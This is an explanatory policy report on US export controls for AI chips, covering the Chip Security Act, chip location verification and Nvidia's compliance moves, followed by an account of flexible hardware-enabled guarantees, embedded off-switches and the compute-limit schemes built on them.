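In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. According to CSIS, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The emphasis was on the chips' location, and a similarly worded House amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require location verification, using whatever technology was feasible when the law took effect.

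The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. As quoted in Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), it requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but lets the Commerce Department choose which kind, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could therefore satisfy the law by having people count chips, without using any HEM. Rehman objects that the audits could be announced in advance, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive.

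The bill also does not require the operating licence. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group describes this as a prohibition, but the quoted words only establish that the act does not require such features, which include both of RAND's mechanisms.

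The main remaining way to locate a chip is the timed exchange of signed messages that O'Gara and colleagues studied. The CAIS Action Fund expects this method to place a chip within about 50 miles and to need only a software update. That precision may be hard to get everywhere, because half a millisecond of unexplained network delay adds nearly 50 miles to the estimate. An error of that size would matter little for a chip that is supposed to be in Norway but is actually in Shanghai.

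Officials also want to know more than a chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes verifying location from verifying who uses a chip and what they use it for. A chip could pass every location check in an approved data centre while a banned company rents it from abroad. Still, the bill's reasoning is in the right order by Heim's test. The threat is smuggling, the assurance is that the chips have not gone somewhere forbidden, and the mechanism follows from that.

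Industry has resisted even this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia's public objection has been about trust. When Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips were secure, the company replied that they contained no kill switches or back doors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that timing-based checks need neither, but overseas customers may not care about the difference.

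On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. These customers must therefore accept location checks to do business with Nvidia, whether or not Congress requires them.

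Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act as of early December 2026, though it was close. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing protested. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of both chambers had already accepted the plan and expected to release the text within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace (2026) that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65%.

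One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. That would rule out much of what Egan and Heim recommend, because customers use rented chips remotely.

Sales of the H200, a generation older than Blackwell, follow a separate policy. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for exports of this class of chip to China with case-by-case review. It capped the chips' performance and their sales volume relative to the American market, and required independent testing in the United States and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. None of the conditions required an operating licence, a fixed set or any other restriction built into the chip. The policy was still in force in December, although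 Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under it.

The Commerce Department tightened other rules in November. Its interim rule increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion to decide which buyers need more safeguards, whereas RAND's proposal would have distinguished between chips.

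None of these measures adopts RAND's idea of exempting a chip because of the safeguards inside it. The closest legislative text is a statement of purpose in the 2025 House amendment, which lists "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries as hoped-for results of better smuggling detection. rebuilding.tech has proposed a more specific measure, a "High Security" certificate for chips with features such as location checks, meters or fixed sets. Its proposal would leave the present controls in place and apply new ones only to chips without the certificate, so manufacturers would add safeguards to avoid a future restriction. RAND proposed exempting chips with safeguards from existing restrictions, which no US export rule had done by early December 2026.

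## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are an attempt to build a third-party inspector into the chip, for use between rival states that want to restrain each other's AI development. A government that exports chips can decide what the chips will allow, and a foreign buyer must accept the terms or look elsewhere. Rival states can't work this way, because neither would accept chips that the other controls. They could ask a third party to inspect both sides and report only whether each had kept the rules, but there may be nobody whom both would trust with their secrets.

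The idea came from David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two requirements. Bypassing the chip's check without permanently disabling the chip must be infeasible, even with sophisticated physical tampering. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

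Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published an interim design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The same four people, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, then produced a three-part report for ARIA in April 2025. Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is an overview. Petrie and Aarne wrote the other two parts, on engineering and international security.

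The proposal became less ambitious over time. Dalrymple had imagined chips that enforced agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The memo therefore described a system without chip registries or human inspections. By 2025 the authors thought this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect its owner's intentions, and nobody could justify relying on new, untested protections without occasional inspections. Inspectors need a list of chips and their owners, so the proposal now required a registry.

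### The processor and the enclosure

In the flexHEG design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip and applies rules to its use. The CNAS security module would check a chip's firmware and licence, whereas the guarantee processor would also examine the chip's workload. It could read the chip's memory, the instructions sent to it, its traffic with other chips, its performance counters and its power use, so anyone trying to cheat would have to falsify all of these consistently.

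Ideally, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, an arrangement called an interlock. The processor could then encrypt the data, detect which chips were working together and block anything the rules forbade. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers could most easily build this into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because operators can replace that card without redesigning the AI chip.

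Deciding whether a computation is allowed is harder, since one chip's share of a large training run may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne most want researchers to develop a method in which software declares each operation as it happens, stating what data the chip uses, what it calculates and where the result goes. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be as fast as one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. Together the declarations describe how the developer produced the model, and the processor can check that description against the rules.

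One simpler method is for the chip to keep logs for a human auditor, much as in Shavit's scheme, but the auditor would see sensitive details. Another is for software to classify the work from its power use and traffic, but someone determined to cheat could adjust a forbidden job until the classifier passed it.

The enclosure's walls contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running if the owner disconnects the power. When the sensors detect tampering, the system erases the chip's secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false reports.

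That may be enough if the chip only provides evidence. If it also enforces rules, the owner might still use it without its keys, so the enclosure would have to destroy the chip. It could do this with a voltage surge, many microscopic fuses, or nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

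Petrie and Aarne concede that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, even before anyone adapts them to handle an AI chip's heat. So the check required in the memo, one that nobody can bypass, is still a research goal.

The design is open source because every participating state would want to look for back doors. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. But publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

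If two blocs could not agree on a processor, each might supply one, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would prevent either bloc from secretly permitting forbidden work, but it would also let either bloc stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

### How a compute limit would work

Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody may train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Their engineers write the limit into new firmware and publish the source code. Each guarantee processor holds the public keys of the states entitled to approve updates, and it installs the firmware only if enough of those states have signed it. Changing one setting could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update could also change who approves later updates.

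Owners might decline to install the new rule. To prevent this, the chips could require a new licence every three months or so, and each licence would state the oldest firmware version still allowed. A chip with older firmware would stop when its current licence ran out. As in offline licensing, none of this requires an internet connection.

To enforce the limit across a cluster, each guarantee processor keeps a log of every chip that has contributed to its data, with each chip's FLOP count. It attaches this log to whatever it sends. The receiving processor adds any missing chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both.

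The log has a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back, the true total is 3,000. If the chips exchanged only running totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data chips exchange during training. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would bring the total above 10^26.

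A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping at 10^26 FLOP, then loading the half-trained model into a "new" run as if it were training data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore allow outside data to be used only after an auditor's approval or a long delay. With a three-month delay, chaining ten runs to reach 10^27 FLOP would take more than two years.

Other gaps are harder to close. The count may miss computation whose results never leave the chip, such as the many failed attempts at a reasoning problem that reinforcement learning can produce. A developer could also train several models separately, each within the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. The combined system might then exceed the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model and suggest adjusting the limits to allow for it.

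### Verifying agreements and enforcing them

The same hardware could support agreements that only verify what states do or agreements that also enforce rules. In a verification-based agreement, chips provide evidence about the computations they run but don't block any, and states rely on sanctions or other retaliation to deter cheating. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations.

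Verification need not reveal much confidential information. A developer could prove that a model used less than a certain amount of compute without giving the exact amount, or prove how it scored on a safety test without showing the examiner the model or seeing the questions. A data centre could account for all its computing capacity to show that it had no room for a hidden training run. But this doesn't cover data centres without flexHEG chips, and an owner can stop providing evidence at any time.

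A chip that enforces rules would still block forbidden computations after someone smuggled it abroad. But Heim's point that hardware cannot distinguish good AI from bad applies. For example, searching a computer system for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

States could also make binding commitments by voluntarily locking their chips into certain rules for a fixed period and proving to others that they had done so. If rivals agreed to renew their commitments well before they expired, a missed renewal would warn the others that a state was preparing to leave the agreement.

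Aarne and Petrie suggest using such assurances to stop one state's lead in AI from frightening its rivals into a pre-emptive attack. Some of their ideas would preserve the balance of power, for example by capping training compute. A leading state could also share its models with rivals, who could run them privately on sealed chips but not copy them. They also consider sovereignty guarantees, under which a state could keep its lead but would promise not to develop technology that undermined others' nuclear deterrents. They acknowledge that this promise has a serious weakness, because it is hard to verify for inventions nobody has foreseen, and by the time one appears, the weaker state may be too far behind to bargain.

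The chips' own rules also raise a sovereignty problem, because a state that accepts compulsory updates gives others some control over its computing. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states, or a large majority of participants, to approve each change. Chips could also fall back on a permanent baseline ruleset if their licence or current rules expired. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a "bill of rights", since it would guarantee that owners could always do some kinds of work. But because it is permanent, nobody could reliably force owners to repair a flaw in it.

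A state that can make its own chips could still leave an agreement by producing some without flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie's simple model suggests that an agreement could be stable if a defector had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying, so these figures are close to the break-even point. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at only 2% would value defecting at about 1.10 and have a reason to do it.

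### Flexibility against simplicity

Both of RAND's mechanisms have counterparts among flexHEG's possible settings. Petrie and colleagues equate their operating licence with RAND's offline licensing, and their limit on cluster size closely resembles RAND's fixed set. But the fixed set was a restriction that might make a chip safe to export, while flexHEG's cluster limit is an example of a baseline ruleset, the minimum that an owner could always keep.

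The larger difference is in who sets the limits and who must trust them. RAND proposed two narrow limits that an exporting country could impose on buyers. FlexHEG is a programmable system that states could use to reassure each other about activities they have not yet chosen to regulate. It must therefore withstand attacks by the states that use it, including any that helped design it. FlexHEG still keeps RAND's bargain of access in return for safeguards. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that hardware checks could ease the conflict between spreading AI widely and keeping it secure.

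The design of flexHEG illustrates why the workshop behind Kulp's 2025 paper favoured narrow mechanisms. It needs a programmable processor, a way to describe computations and a system for updates, and a flaw in any of them might let a state unlock all its chips. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) cited HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. This is good evidence that the firmware can be made secure but weaker evidence for the enclosure, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier is secure.

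How much this matters depends on the rule being enforced. A state would have to compromise many chips to evade a training limit, but only one to steal a model stored on them. FlexHEG could be secure enough to enforce compute limits well before it was secure enough for rivals to share their best models.

The authors accept that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that requiring several states to approve each rule would make it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political goals. They add that chips used only for verification would give governments no new coercive power. The proposal assumes that governments will come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology. If they do, they will probably impose some form of oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make it less intrusive.

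The approval requirement protects the states whose signatures count, but a country outside that group would have little protection if the members agreed to withhold its licences. The argument about coercion also overlooks how much more easily a government could demand records if every chip produced reliable ones. Verification with voluntary updates is still clearly the safer configuration, and Petrie and colleagues conclude that it would probably best preserve the privacy that Dalrymple originally wanted.

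### Progress towards 2027

The 2024 memo invited research teams to submit proposals, although it was not itself a funding call, and said that funders were expected to open calls soon. The goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept already under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail, but an interlock would observe much more than that.

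Part II aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use the same hardware for years. Petrie and Aarne proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system. If adding flexHEG to existing hardware proved easy, they thought deployment could follow in two to four years.

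Building it into new AI chips would take longer. They estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer started work until the new chips displaced older ones in frontier development. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

As of early December 2026, no chipmaker appears to have announced an AI chip with both a guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure. Some of the parts exist separately: IBM sells cryptographic devices in tamper-responsive enclosures, Nvidia's chips can attest to the software they run, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan have designed security processors. US policymakers' recent interest in location checks gives chipmakers little reason to combine these parts, because such checks need neither a guarantee processor nor a sealed enclosure.

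### Thousands of off-switches

Petrie has since returned to the simpler idea of licensing. His 2024 firmware design had a single check that a skilled attacker might disable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions or the routing of data.

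Each block meters its own work, much as the whole chip does in the firmware design. Unlike the chip in that design, each block generates a random number when it needs a licence, and the authoriser signs a licence for that number alone. An old licence cannot be reused because the next random number will be different, so the blocks do not need the permanent record of used licences that the firmware design requires.

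An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Some blocks could use different cryptography, or none, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock them all. The main aim is to stop a secret group with perhaps $1 billion to spend from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a nation state that attacks the chips openly.

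The random numbers have to leave the data centre, which may worry owners who isolate their machines to protect secrets. The blocks also require a new generation of chips, and the basic version cannot distinguish between workloads. Petrie suggests that later versions could approve only particular models or workloads and require several parties to authorise them, which would make the design more like flexHEG. The signing keys would remain a weak point, because anyone who stole them could license the chips freely, however many blocks each chip contained.
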